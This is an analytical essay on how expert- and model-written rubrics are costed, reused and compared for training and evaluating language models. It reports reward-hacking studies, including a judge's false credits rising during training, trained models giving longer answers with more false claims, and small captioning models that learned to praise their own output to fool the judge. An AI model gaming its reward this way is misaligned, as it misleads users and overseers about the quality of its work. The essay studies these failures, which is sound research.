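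Of the five smaller sets, only two come with figures for hours. In ProfBench, 10 to 20 hours per task adds up to between 800 and 1,600 hours for 80 tasks. That covers inventing the question, writing the rubric and grading three models' answers, but apparently not the reviewers' time. ResearchRubrics took about 28 hours per prompt, or more than an hour per criterion. Its total counts three people's work on every prompt, and it may include the time nine annotators spent grading 303 reports. Writing the rubric alone would have taken less in both cases. (Bencheck and colleagues mention 2.7 hours per task for APEX, but that is their estimate of how long a professional would need to do the task itself.)

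The number of criteria is a poor measure of how many hours experts worked. When Mercor doubled APEX from 200 cases to 400, the total number of criteria rose only from 5,818 to about 5,900. The new cases had shorter rubrics, and Bencheck and colleagues also removed "excess criteria" from the old ones. Much of the original work therefore went into criteria that Mercor later decided it didn't need.

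### One task from draft to approval

Wang and colleagues publish the history of a single physics task, which shows where the hours go. They barred the use of language models throughout. An author and a reviewer, both with a background in the field, took it through these stages:

1. The author submits a question about an atom with five energy levels. The answer is a 3 × 3 matrix describing how the atom's quantum state changes when its controls go through a closed cycle.
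2. The reviewer asks for major edits. The question should specify the basis, or set of reference states, in which to report the matrix. It should also make clear whether a product of several matrices is acceptable or only a single simplified one.
3. The author makes the changes and splits some multistep parts into separate tasks. The reviewer approves the question.
4. The author writes the rubric, giving each criterion a justification, a level of importance and a type. One criterion requires the answer to state explicitly the set of states from which the calculation starts.
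5. The reviewer finds that the rubric covers the whole derivation, but that several criteria use symbols defined only in earlier criteria. The author rewrites them so that each can stand alone, and the reviewer approves the rubric.
6. The author grades answers from three AI models against every criterion, with a short reason for each verdict. The reviewer suggests small corrections, the author makes them, and the reviewer approves the grades.

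Few of the reviewer's comments on the rubric were about physics. A physicist marking the answers would have known what the symbols meant, but the AI judge for ProfBench receives only the answer and one criterion, without the question or the rest of the rubric. Experts are therefore paid partly to put their knowledge in a form the judge can apply.

Writing rubrics seems to be a skill of its own. In ProfBench, reviewers marked 41.4% of criteria as needing improvement at some stage, even though the people who wrote them had passed a test of both their subject knowledge and their understanding of the task. Mercor likewise interviews applicants about their field for 30 to 45 minutes, then pays the promising ones to take a one- to two-hour test in writing prompts and rubrics. It also dropped people who later did poorly. The know-how has commercial value too. Wang and colleagues had planned to publish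 a longer list of requirements for a good rubric, but their vendor considers some of it confidential.

The process also favors questions with definite answers. The reviewer praised the physics question for being "non open-ended", and Wang and colleagues asked their experts to avoid questions that need creative answers, because originality is hard to measure objectively. In an investment-banking example from APEX, all ten criteria are numbers with a tolerance. One requires a net annual return of 29.79% and accepts anything from 29.49% to 30.09%. A financier had to work out these figures, but with them, grading is close to the automatic checks used for math problems. Expert-written rubrics thus mix professional judgment with worked solutions, and grading against worked solutions requires much less trust in the judge.

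### Agreement on a finished rubric

PRBench has the most thorough published check on whether other professionals accept the criteria. After editing, independent experts marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" based on whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant. They agreed with 93.9%. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, they rejected about 1,200 of the 19,356 criteria.

This is good evidence that few of the criteria are plainly wrong. It doesn't establish that another lawyer would have written a similar rubric, because the reviewer starts from the author's list. Sharma and colleagues worry about this effect, called anchoring, when people check rubrics drafted by a language model, so they had people write all of theirs from scratch. A respected colleague's list may anchor a reviewer just as much. Reviewers who vote on each criterion also have no direct way to object that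 one is missing.

The vote doesn't test the weights either. One PRBench question asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets after a market shock without being forced to sell. Its author gave 10 points, the maximum, for naming at least three numerical warning signs, and 7 points for recommending secured borrowing arranged in advance. Another banker might accept both criteria as accurate and relevant but think the borrowing should count for more. Akyürek and colleagues tried to make the weights more consistent by having authors pick one of six levels, from "critically detrimental" to "critically important", before choosing a number within it. That should reduce careless weights, but the balance between the criteria is still largely one professional's opinion, reviewed by a colleague.

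### How far a rubric can be reused

The case for paying for all this work rests on reuse. Suppose a developer trains a model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and samples 16 answers to each. One pass yields

3,500 × 16 = 56,000 scored answers

from 3,500 rubrics. With about 11 criteria per rubric, the AI judge returns some 616,000 yes-or-no verdicts, and a second pass needs no more work from physicians.

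Actual training runs are at least this large. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chinese company Ant Group, used 4,000 HealthBench prompts and went through them ten times, with four answers per prompt on each pass. That makes 160,000 scored answers, or 40 per rubric. Lan and colleagues at Amazon used 4,000 prompts with 16 answers each, which makes 64,000 scored answers per pass.

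A reward model fitted to human comparisons can score an unlimited number of answers, as a rubric can, so counting 16 uses of a rubric against a single use of a comparison exaggerates the rubric's advantage in efficiency. If people compared the answers directly, each comparison would label only one pair, so pairing off 56,000 answers would take 28,000 comparisons, and the next pass would take 28,000 more.

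A developer can reuse a rubric to score many answers to the same prompt. But a rubric about a dose of bicarbonate is useless for grading advice about a rash, so a developer with rubrics for 3,500 prompts needs another one for the next prompt. A reward model trained on comparisons can score answers to new prompts right away, though its scores are less certain than a rubric's and become less trustworthy as the prompts differ more from those in the comparisons.

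An elaborate rubric also has to be reused many times before the expert time per scored answer becomes small. At ProfBench's 10 to 20 hours per task, one pass with 16 answers works out at roughly 40 to 75 minutes per scored answer. Ten passes reduce that to between four and eight minutes, but extra passes help only while the model still misses some criteria. HealthBench rubrics are about a third as long and probably took much less time each.

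Wang and colleagues suggest a way to keep using a rubric for longer without paying experts again. Their tasks come with supporting documents, which experts shortened to at most 20 pages each. Giving a model the full documents, or none, makes the task harder without changing the rubric. In their tests, withholding the documents lowered two models' scores by 9.4 and 11.9 percentage points. This works for benchmarks where finding information is part of the difficulty, but it would do little for a short medical question that the model already answers well.

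### The same few datasets in later research

HealthBench is public, so researchers at other companies also benefit from OpenAI's investment in physicians. Ant Group and Amazon both trained on it without recruiting their own panels. Ye and colleagues call such expert-written data costly to collect, and they say the main limitation of their study is that it uses only HealthBench.

Other researchers describe the same shortage. Akyürek and colleagues write that rubric-based professional benchmarks are often small or private, and suspect that the cost of expert annotation is one reason. Wang and colleagues say that each task takes a long time and that people such as physics PhDs with industry experience are hard to recruit. They chose their four fields partly by which experts they could find within their time and budget. Another complaint, from He and colleagues, is that most existing instruction-following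 benchmarks rely on prompts or rubrics written by language models. They also consider human labeling impractical for large-scale training data, so they used a small expert-written set to train a model that writes rubrics.

The available numbers bear them out. Mercor has since released another set, which Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, describe as 480 long tasks created by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. The public parts of all seven datasets add up as follows:

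| Dataset | Public tasks |
|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 |
| AdvancedIF | 1,645 |
| PRBench | 1,100 |
| APEX-Agents | 480 |
| ResearchRubrics | 101 |
| APEX, extended | 100 |
| ProfBench | 40 |
| Total | 8,466 |

HealthBench accounts for 59% of the total, or 73% without AdvancedIF, whose tasks may not need professional knowledge. Other public sets exist, but these are among the larger ones. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write the rubrics for a medical training set of about 20,000 prompts. Writing that many rubrics by hand at the rates for ProfBench and ResearchRubrics would take 200,000 to 560,000 hours. That is likely an overestimate for ordinary medical questions, which need shorter rubrics.

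Companies deliberately keep some of the expert work private so that models can't train on it. Mercor keeps the 400 main APEX cases closed, NVIDIA withholds half of ProfBench, and Scale AI has a private set alongside PRBench. A benchmark loses much of its value once models have trained on its questions, so the same rubric can't easily be both public training data and a clean test.

Dependence on one panel also limits what researchers can conclude. Lan and colleagues split HealthBench at random into training and test questions. Ye and colleagues trained on its 4,000 easier questions and tested on the 1,000 hardest. In both studies, physicians from the same project wrote the criteria for the training and test questions. A higher test score therefore means that the model's answers to new questions come closer to that project's standards. A different group of physicians might well agree with those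 standards, but neither split tests this.

So far, the newer datasets have appeared more often as tests than as training data. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports results on the single-turn part of AdvancedIF. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a new AI model, includes results on APEX-Agents.

Text that experts have already written for other reasons is a cheaper source of expert knowledge. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, a benchmark of 21,400 questions in 75 research fields. The set has more than twice as many questions as the seven public sets combined. Its rubrics average about 7.5 items. Some items come from survey papers written by specialists, and others come from a model's own knowledge or from checks on citations. The rubrics still depend on specialists' labor, but nobody had to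 commission it for this purpose. This approach needs good published reviews, which academic fields have but many occupations lack.

### Occupations without a benchmark

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* shows how unevenly benchmarks cover different kinds of work. It uses O*NET, a US government database that divides the workforce into 923 occupations and lists 18,797 tasks they involve. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks and had a language model match each of their prompts to these tasks. A task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it.

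By that standard, 924 tasks are covered, just under 5% of the total. Only 208 of the 923 occupations (23%) have at least one covered task, and six of the 22 job families have none. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage, based on another model's estimates of how much time each task takes.

| Job family | Occupations covered |
|---|---|
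| Computer and math | 29 of 36 |
| Legal | 5 of 7 |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 |
| Education and library | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

The benchmarks tend to cover occupations with higher total wages better. For example, they cover many of the tasks lawyers do but hardly any that legal secretaries or court clerks do, even where AI is about as relevant to the work.

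The map includes only benchmarks in which a model carries out a task, not those in which it answers questions or gives advice. That rule seems to exclude HealthBench and PRBench, so the low count for healthcare leaves out the largest expert-written set. Mercor also capped the number of benchmarks per job family and left out those that leading models have already mastered. It calls the results provisional and acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is. The map counts benchmark prompts regardless of how they are graded, so it isn't a direct count of human-written rubrics. Mercor sells the expert work that could fill the gaps, so it has an interest in making them look large.

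Even so, the map allows a rough estimate of the work needed to fill the gaps by hand. Giving each of the remaining 17,873 tasks five prompts would take at most about 89,000 new prompts. At 10 to 20 hours per prompt, that is 0.9 to 1.8 million hours, or a year's work for 450 to 900 people. The true number would be lower, since one prompt can match several tasks and some tasks already have a few prompts. Many physical tasks are also unsuited to written answers and rubrics.

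A project of that size is far beyond the research teams behind these datasets, but a large company or a group of them could manage it. It would produce only a sparse set of tests, though. Five prompts per task are too few for training, given that Ye and colleagues and Lan and colleagues each used 4,000 for medical conversations alone. Training at that depth across hundreds of occupations would take millions of rubrics, and some would need replacing as models learned to meet them. Hand-written rubrics can plausibly cover the most valuable professions in depth or the whole economy very thinly. Covering the whole economy in depth would require models to write most of the criteria.

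## Training experiments that vary who writes the rubric

To test directly whether model-written rubrics are good enough for training, researchers train the same model several times on the same prompts, change only the source of the rubrics, and compare the resulting models on new prompts. Scale AI has published two such comparisons that include human-written rubrics. A model's rubrics worked as well as physicians' rubrics in one, but the human-written rubrics worked better in the other.

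### Six ways to train on the same medical questions

Gunjal and colleagues ran the earlier comparison on HealthBench, where physicians had already written a rubric for every prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 of the prompts, held out 1,000 for testing, and tried six kinds of feedback:

| What the model learned from | Test score |
|---|---|
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |
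| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| A judge's comparison with the reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| A judge's mark from 1 to 10, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Imitation of expert answers, no reward | 20.4% |

All three runs with rubrics used implicit scoring, with one overall mark per answer.

The model-written rubrics with references finished 1.1 points ahead of the physicians' rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues call the two comparable, and they give no error bars for these scores. A rough estimate is still possible. If scores on single prompts typically lie about 30 points from the average, an average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of

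30 / √1,000 ≈ 0.95 points

and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Testing both models on the same prompts makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but chance differences between training runs make it less so.

The 1.1-point lead over the physicians is no evidence that the model wrote better rubrics, because other results in the study vary by similar amounts. A setup that looks the same as the one in the top row scored 37.2% in a separate test of rubric design. Rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a score of 31.9%, against 31.1% for rubrics from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and that difference is probably chance. The 3.9-point gain from using reference answers is about three standard errors, so it is more likely to be real.

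The model that wrote the top-scoring rubrics in this experiment worked from reference answers that contained expert knowledge. HealthBench comes with expert-written answers, and Gunjal and colleagues count 4,203 prompts with an ideal answer that licensed clinicians had vetted.

Training a model to imitate the same answers gave the lowest score of all. Ye and colleagues got an even worse result when they trained Qwen3-32B to imitate HealthBench's ideal answers, as its score on the 1,000 hardest prompts fell from 0.199 to almost zero. They attribute this partly to training without written-out reasoning. But Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, also found that HealthBench's human-written answers don't score highly on HealthBench's own rubrics. A doctor answering a patient probably leaves out much of what the same doctor would list when asked what a good answer should contain.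 Someone writing a rubric can take the facts from the short answer and still ask for more.

A better rubric writer could make up for some of the missing references. The 32.0% run used rubrics written by OpenAI's o3-mini. When Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write them instead, also without references, the score was 34.2%, which is 0.6 points below the score with the physicians' rubrics. Both models are now old, and a current one may need the reference answers less.

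Both sides of the dispute can cite these results. A model could write the criteria without a measurable loss, which supports the view that rubrics free developers from expert labor. But the model did best with answers that clinicians had checked, which suggests that rubrics still depend on experts. The test also relied on physicians, because their criteria determined every score in the table. Without those criteria, the researchers couldn't have known that the model-written rubrics were good.

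Physicians from the same project wrote both the test rubrics and the training rubrics for one of the runs. This should have favored that run, so a tie is a good result for the model-written rubrics. But implicit scoring lets the judge apply criteria that a rubric omits, which would make good and mediocre rubrics look more alike. The same judge, GPT-4o-mini, also scored both the training and test answers, so a model could gain on the test by learning what that judge wrongly accepts.

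### A second comparison, with human-written rubrics ahead

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* reports the other direct comparison. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with human-written rubrics on two sets of prompts, 1,500 everyday requests and 1,864 expert-written problems in physics, chemistry, biology and math. They also trained it on the same prompts with rubrics written by o3-mini, apparently without reference answers. They tested the trained models on held-out prompts from each set and on four public benchmarks.

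| Training set and measure | Judge's mark, no rubric | Model-written rubrics | Human-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday: rubric score | 58.8 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| Everyday: win rate | 51.3 | 52.8 | 62.2 |
| Everyday: AlpacaEval win rate | 42.2 | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| Everyday: AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 26.9 | 28.2 | 28.0 |
| Everyday: Arena-Hard win rate | 51.0 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| Expert: rubric score | 36.7 | 37.1 | 39.2 |
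| Expert: win rate | 44.0 | 46.4 | 51.8 |
| Expert: GPQA accuracy | 34.5 | 36.6 | 36.2 |
| Expert: GSM8K accuracy | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.9 |

Human-written rubrics did better on seven of the nine measures and trailed by only 0.2 and 0.4 points on the other two. These figures have no error bars either, but the leads of 9.4, 6.9 and 5.4 points in win rates are harder to attribute to chance. However, the 6.9-point lead on AlpacaEval disappears once the benchmark corrects for length, so part of the advantage may have come from longer answers.

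The model-written rubrics barely improved on having no rubric. Splitting a judgment into criteria therefore produces a gain only if the criteria include something the judge wouldn't have checked anyway.

Reference answers may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Without them, model-written rubrics trailed human-written ones by 2.8 points on HealthBench, 2.2 on the everyday prompts and 2.1 on the expert prompts. Model-written rubrics matched human-written ones only when they were based on clinicians' answers. The three gaps are similar, but all come from o3-mini, so they don't describe models in general.

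Scale AI sells expert-written data, so it has an interest in human-written rubrics performing better. The HealthBench result went against that interest, and the later result was in line with it. The two papers share two authors, so the company's interest alone can't explain both results, but a replication by researchers elsewhere would be very useful.

A more recent experiment improves the rubric writer but doesn't include human-written rubrics. It comes from Tkachenko and colleagues at Handshake AI, which also sells expert data. Their method, Rubricon, has a language model draft five rubrics for a prompt and then tests them on sample answers from a strong model and a weak one. Each criterion gets an "edge", the share of strong answers that meet it minus the share of weak answers that do. If four of five strong answers and one of three weak ones meet a criterion, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33 =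 0.47. The method keeps the draft with the highest average edge, adds criteria for problems the draft missed, and removes any criterion with an edge below −0.10.

Rubricon assumes that the stronger model usually gives the better answer. This is reasonable when the two models were released years apart, but Rubricon can't correct a mistake that strong models make more often than weak ones.

Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, once with Rubricon's rubrics and once with rubrics from RRD, the best competing automatic method. They then used physicians' rubrics to score both models' answers to 500 held-out prompts. The model trained with Rubricon scored 0.0315 higher, with a 95% interval from 0.021 to 0.043. The scores, inferred from the percentages they report, were roughly 0.61 before training, 0.70 with RRD and 0.73 with Rubricon. The Rubricon model also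 scored higher when two other AI judges graded the same answers.

These gains came from rubrics that agreed only modestly with the physicians. When Tkachenko and colleagues used each kind of rubric to rank eight models' answers to HealthBench prompts, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.39, where 1 means the same order. A rubric can evidently help train a model even if it doesn't rank good answers as an expert would. But Rubricon also received HealthBench's expert-written answers as examples, so the experiment did not test rubric writing without experts.

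### Physicians' rubrics with the model as its own judge

Ye and colleagues kept the physicians' rubrics and removed the outside judge. Their model, Qwen3-32B, checks its own answers against the physicians' criteria and learns from its own verdicts. As the model changes, so does the judge. GPT-4.1 scored the results on the 1,000 hardest HealthBench prompts:

| Judge during training | Score on the hardest prompts |
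|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.147 |
| A fixed copy of Qwen3-32B | 0.446 |
| The model itself | 0.486 |
| The model itself, with more random sampling of verdicts | 0.500 |

OpenAI had reported a score of 0.462 for GPT-5 in 2025, so a much smaller open model outscored GPT-5 on this test without a stronger model grading its training. The self-grading runs also needed half as many processors because they didn't run a separate judge.

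This is strong evidence that the judge doesn't need more knowledge than the model being trained, at least when the rubric contains the medical knowledge. Qwen3-32B was a lenient judge, scoring its own answers from before training at 0.288, while GPT-4.1 scored them at 0.147. Leniency that affects all answers equally does little harm, since GRPO only compares answers within the same group.

Ye and colleagues also trained on 4,000 synthetic examples made to resemble the HealthBench examples. The model improved, but less than it did with the physicians' data. They conclude that expert data gives better guidance, which fits the comparison on everyday and expert prompts. But the synthetic set replaced the prompts as well as the criteria, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of who writes the rubric.

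The trained model's answers also became longer, less concise and harder to read, so it did worse on communication. Its gains were largest in completeness and in responding to the context of a conversation. If the test rubrics mostly reward answers for including things, part of the rise from 0.147 to 0.500 may have come from the model learning to include more.

### Cheaper substitutes for expert criteria

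Human-written rubrics take the least work when one list is used for every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues tested a list of four equally weighted criteria, under which an answer should be free of errors, complete, concise and useful in practice. The resulting model was worse than those trained with prompt-specific rubrics. They explain that a generic list omits both what a particular question requires and the mistakes people commonly make on it.

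Adding a fixed list of general requirements to a good rubric doesn't reliably help either. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, this lowered the rubric score on everyday prompts from 61.0 to 59.4 and raised it on expert prompts from 39.2 to 39.7. Most of a rubric's value seems to come from details specific to the prompt, which are also the expensive part to write.

One way to limit the expense is to train a rubric generator on a small set of expert-written rubrics, as He and colleagues did. They also trained the judge on human verdicts on answers. Training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with both raised its AdvancedIF score by 6.7 percentage points. That gain comes from the whole system, so we can't tell from it how the generated rubrics compare with the experts' own.

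Reusing existing expert-written criteria costs very little. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on 402 AdvancedIF prompts using the original criteria, and the judge's verdicts cost about $12. The training score rose until the third pass through the prompts and then fell.

Existing documents can supply criteria for training, as they do for the ResearchQA benchmark. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The judge has access to the source material, but the model being trained does not. Trained this way, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct earned 71.7% of the possible reward on held-out rubrics and improved on four math and science benchmarks unrelated to the documents.

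The lowest published price comes from image captioning. Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *RubiCap*, work at Apple and the University of Wisconsin–Madison and train models to describe pictures in detail. Their method makes a rubric for each picture without human involvement:

1. Five models from different families describe the picture.
2. Another model call compares these descriptions with the one from the model in training. It treats a detail as correct only if at least three of the five mention it.
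3. It turns each important thing the trainee missed or got wrong into a yes-or-no criterion, with a weight of 1, 2 or 3.
4. During training, a small text-only model checks new captions against the criteria without seeing the picture.

For 50,000 pictures, the paid models cost $517 for captions and $111 for rubrics, a total of $628, or about $0.013 per picture. Huang and colleagues compare this with $5 to $10 for a commercial human caption, which would come to $250,000 to $500,000 for the whole set.

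This comparison is between rubrics and captions, and Huang and colleagues don't test human-written rubrics. They consider criteria even harder for people to write than captions, so human-written rubrics might cost more than $10 per picture. Their results show that model-written rubrics can be very cheap, but not how much quality, if any, a developer loses by using them instead of human-written ones.

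An AI judge preferred the trained 7-billion-parameter model's captions to expert-refined human captions in more than half of comparisons, and experts whom the researchers recruited ranked the model above the competing models. Training the base model to imitate the human captions made it worse, much as imitation had failed on HealthBench.

The method may not carry over to medicine. Most people can see whether a cake has writing on it, and several good vision models will usually agree about it because each has read the image correctly. But if five models had learned the same outdated drug dose, they would also agree, and the rubric would require that dose.

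They also trained models without rubrics, using a judge that scored each caption from 0 to 10 against a reference caption. The smaller models learned to praise their own captions, with lines such as "This image description is absolutely correct and complete", and hardly described the picture. One of them won only 7.8% of its comparisons with the untrained model. A specific criterion such as "identifies the inscription on the cake" is much harder to satisfy with praise, whoever wrote it.

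### Whether a rubric can be written once

A rubric that separates good answers from bad ones at the start of training may reward something else later, because training changes the answers. The economic case for expert-written rubrics, however, assumes that one rubric can guide a whole training run. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, studies how rubric rewards go wrong during training through reward hacking, which means collecting reward without doing the intended task well. The paper separates hacking that exploits the judge's mistakes from hacking that exploits gaps in the rubric.

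To measure the judge's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts with model-written rubrics. They used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, in some runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. Every 25 steps, three leading models from different companies checked the same answers against the same criteria. The researchers then looked only at criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check:

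exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reference judges reject / weight of all new credits

If the training judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three reference judges reject four of them, the rate is 40%. This estimate is conservative because it counts only unanimous rejections.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
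| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria. By the end of training, nearly two thirds of its new credits were wrong. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, so answers that the judge wrongly credits become more common. A judge that is accurate enough for a one-time test may therefore be too inaccurate to train against.

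The damage was also visible on HealthBench, which was not used in this training. With the weak judge, the medical model peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, it reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in the six-way comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, so small differences in that table are even less reliable.

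Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited answers with claims they hadn't stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. In almost a third of cases, the criterion asked for two things and the answer contained only one. A careful rubric writer could prevent many of these errors by splitting such criteria, so better rubrics can make up for some of a judge's weakness.

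Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. As training succeeds, the two probabilities move closer together because the model has learned the rubric's criteria. When they stop converging, it is probably time to stop training. The signal's correlations with the reference judges' scores were between 0.91 and 0.97. It can help a developer avoid training too long, but it doesn't identify a missing criterion.

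### Gaps that a better judge can't fix

The other problem remained even with a more accurate judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference models compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge with answers from the untrained model. The reference models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they were not.

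On a seven-point scale, the judges without rubrics rated the trained model 1.07 points better on completeness, but 0.85 points worse on factual correctness, 1.10 worse on relevance and 2.91 worse on conciseness. Its answers had become longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

The rubrics help explain why. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted almost 13,000 criteria by what a judge must check. Criteria that reward an answer for including something accounted for 90.2% of the weight, and those that require a claim to be true or something undesirable to be absent accounted for only 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. Nobody can list every way an answer might mislead a patient, while the facts it should mention are easy to list.

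The judges without rubrics were also AI models, and their overall impressions may give too much weight to brevity. Each configuration had only one training run, and the link between the types of criteria and the decline in quality is a correlation. Still, the rise in false claims is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

Models wrote all the training rubrics, so the experiment doesn't test whether experts would have written safer ones. Experts might have, since HealthBench's physician-written rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on truth and on things to avoid, well over twice the share in the model-written rubrics. But 76.1% of the weight still rewards inclusion, and Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated their analysis with physicians' criteria. HealthBench therefore shares some of the weakness, as do the training results that rely on it, including those of Ye and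 colleagues.

An earlier result from Gunjal and colleagues suggests that models write poor pitfall criteria. When they removed all of these criteria from their model-written rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that writing good pitfall criteria requires anticipating the most common or dangerous mistakes, which often takes human intuition and expertise. If they are right, developers would get more from an hour of a physician's time by asking what a plausible answer might get wrong than by asking for another fact to include.

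### Who repairs a rubric during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* adds criteria as failures appear during training, since a rubric's author may not foresee them all. At each training step, o3-mini compares eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version and uses the differences to write new weighted criteria for the prompt. It removes duplicates, which leaves about eight, and the judge scores answers with the old and new criteria together.

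A short theorem in the paper explains why this should help. Suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of all relevant criteria, but the rubric contains only some of them. The distance between the training direction under the true reward and the direction under the rubric is then at most

S × (sum of the absolute weights of the missing criteria)

where S depends on the model in training and not on the rubric. Adding a missing criterion worth 4 points lowers this limit twice as much as adding one worth 2. The theorem assumes that the new criteria and their weights are correct, and o3-mini has no special authority on either.

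With the better version of the method, adding o3-mini's criteria to human-written rubrics raised the rubric score from 61.0 to 63.2 on everyday prompts and from 39.2 to 41.5 on expert ones. The held-out rubrics contained only human-written criteria, so the improvement did not come just from satisfying the criteria o3-mini added. On AlpacaEval, the win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0% and the length-adjusted rate from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers don't explain all of the gain.

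In the same study, human-written rubrics beat model-written ones by 2.2 and 2.1 points, and the model's additions then raised scores by about as much again, 2.2 and 2.3 points. But every run with additions started from a human-written rubric. The researchers don't report what happens when a model both writes the original rubric and repairs it, which would remove the need for human rubric authors.

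Some of the new criteria target reward hacking directly, for example by requiring answers to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration". Others are odd, such as one that rules out any process that needs modern technology to reproduce. That criterion may suit a particular prompt, but unless a person checks the additions, a strange criterion affects the reward like any other.

Other repairs don't need subject experts either. He and colleagues added their own criteria to discourage answers written to fool the judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses language models to fix defects in a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. This makes it harder for the model to specialize in a few easy criteria, but it can't add criteria missing from the original rubric.

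It would be difficult for people to repair rubrics during training. A run can involve hundreds of steps with dozens of prompts in each, and training would have to pause while physicians compared the model's answers. Huang and colleagues chose not to update even their model-written rubrics during training because of the cost and delay. Experts could more realistically review a sample of answers and revise the rubrics between runs.

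Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve automatically generated rubrics, which they say takes far less time than writing rubrics from scratch. Their employer would benefit if developers followed this advice. The advice is still sensible for medical rubrics, but their training experiment included no expert-edited rubrics, so it did not measure the value of that review.

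## Tests of whether model-written rubrics identify the better answer

Training experiments test a rubric indirectly, through the resulting model. A more direct test gives a judge the rubric and two answers to the same prompt, then checks whether the judge picks the answer people preferred. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on 1,147 pairs of answers. The judges picked the preferred answer far more often with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves.

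### The same judge with and without a human-written rubric

The pairs come from existing preference datasets. About 37% are general chat, 24% coding, 24% science and math, 9% instruction following and 7% safety. Nine annotators wrote the rubrics, all practitioners or PhD candidates in computer science or related fields with experience evaluating language models. They read only the prompts, so they couldn't fit the criteria to an answer they preferred. Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each prompt. A senior reviewer then merged their lists, keeping what they agreed on and removing anything subjective, ambiguous or inessential. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria.

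Each judge chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with the human-written rubric. The table shows how often each judge picked the answer people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
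| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would identify the better answer 50% of the time. Apart from DeepSeek-v3.2, the models gained only 1.6 to 6.5 points from writing a rubric, while the human-written rubrics added another 22 to 28 points. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge tested, did 13 points better with a human-written rubric than Gemini-3-Pro did with its own, so the content of the rubric mattered more than the strength of the judge.

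More computing didn't close the gap. When Zhang and colleagues sampled more rubrics from GPT-4o-mini, its accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% with four samples to 46.8% with 32. Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57%. Having the models revise their rubrics several times changed accuracy by about a point at most. By contrast, two randomly chosen human-written criteria raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy to 75.4%, and eight raised it to 85.3%.

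### What the model-written rubrics missed

One prompt asks for generic Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for the MongoDB database and handles "all the cases". The annotators considered handling every case unrealistic. Their rubric requires an answer to say so, to define which queries it supports and which it excludes, and to provide code for the supported ones. The model-written rubric requires the code to handle every case. It also requires specific libraries and a design pattern that the user never mentioned.

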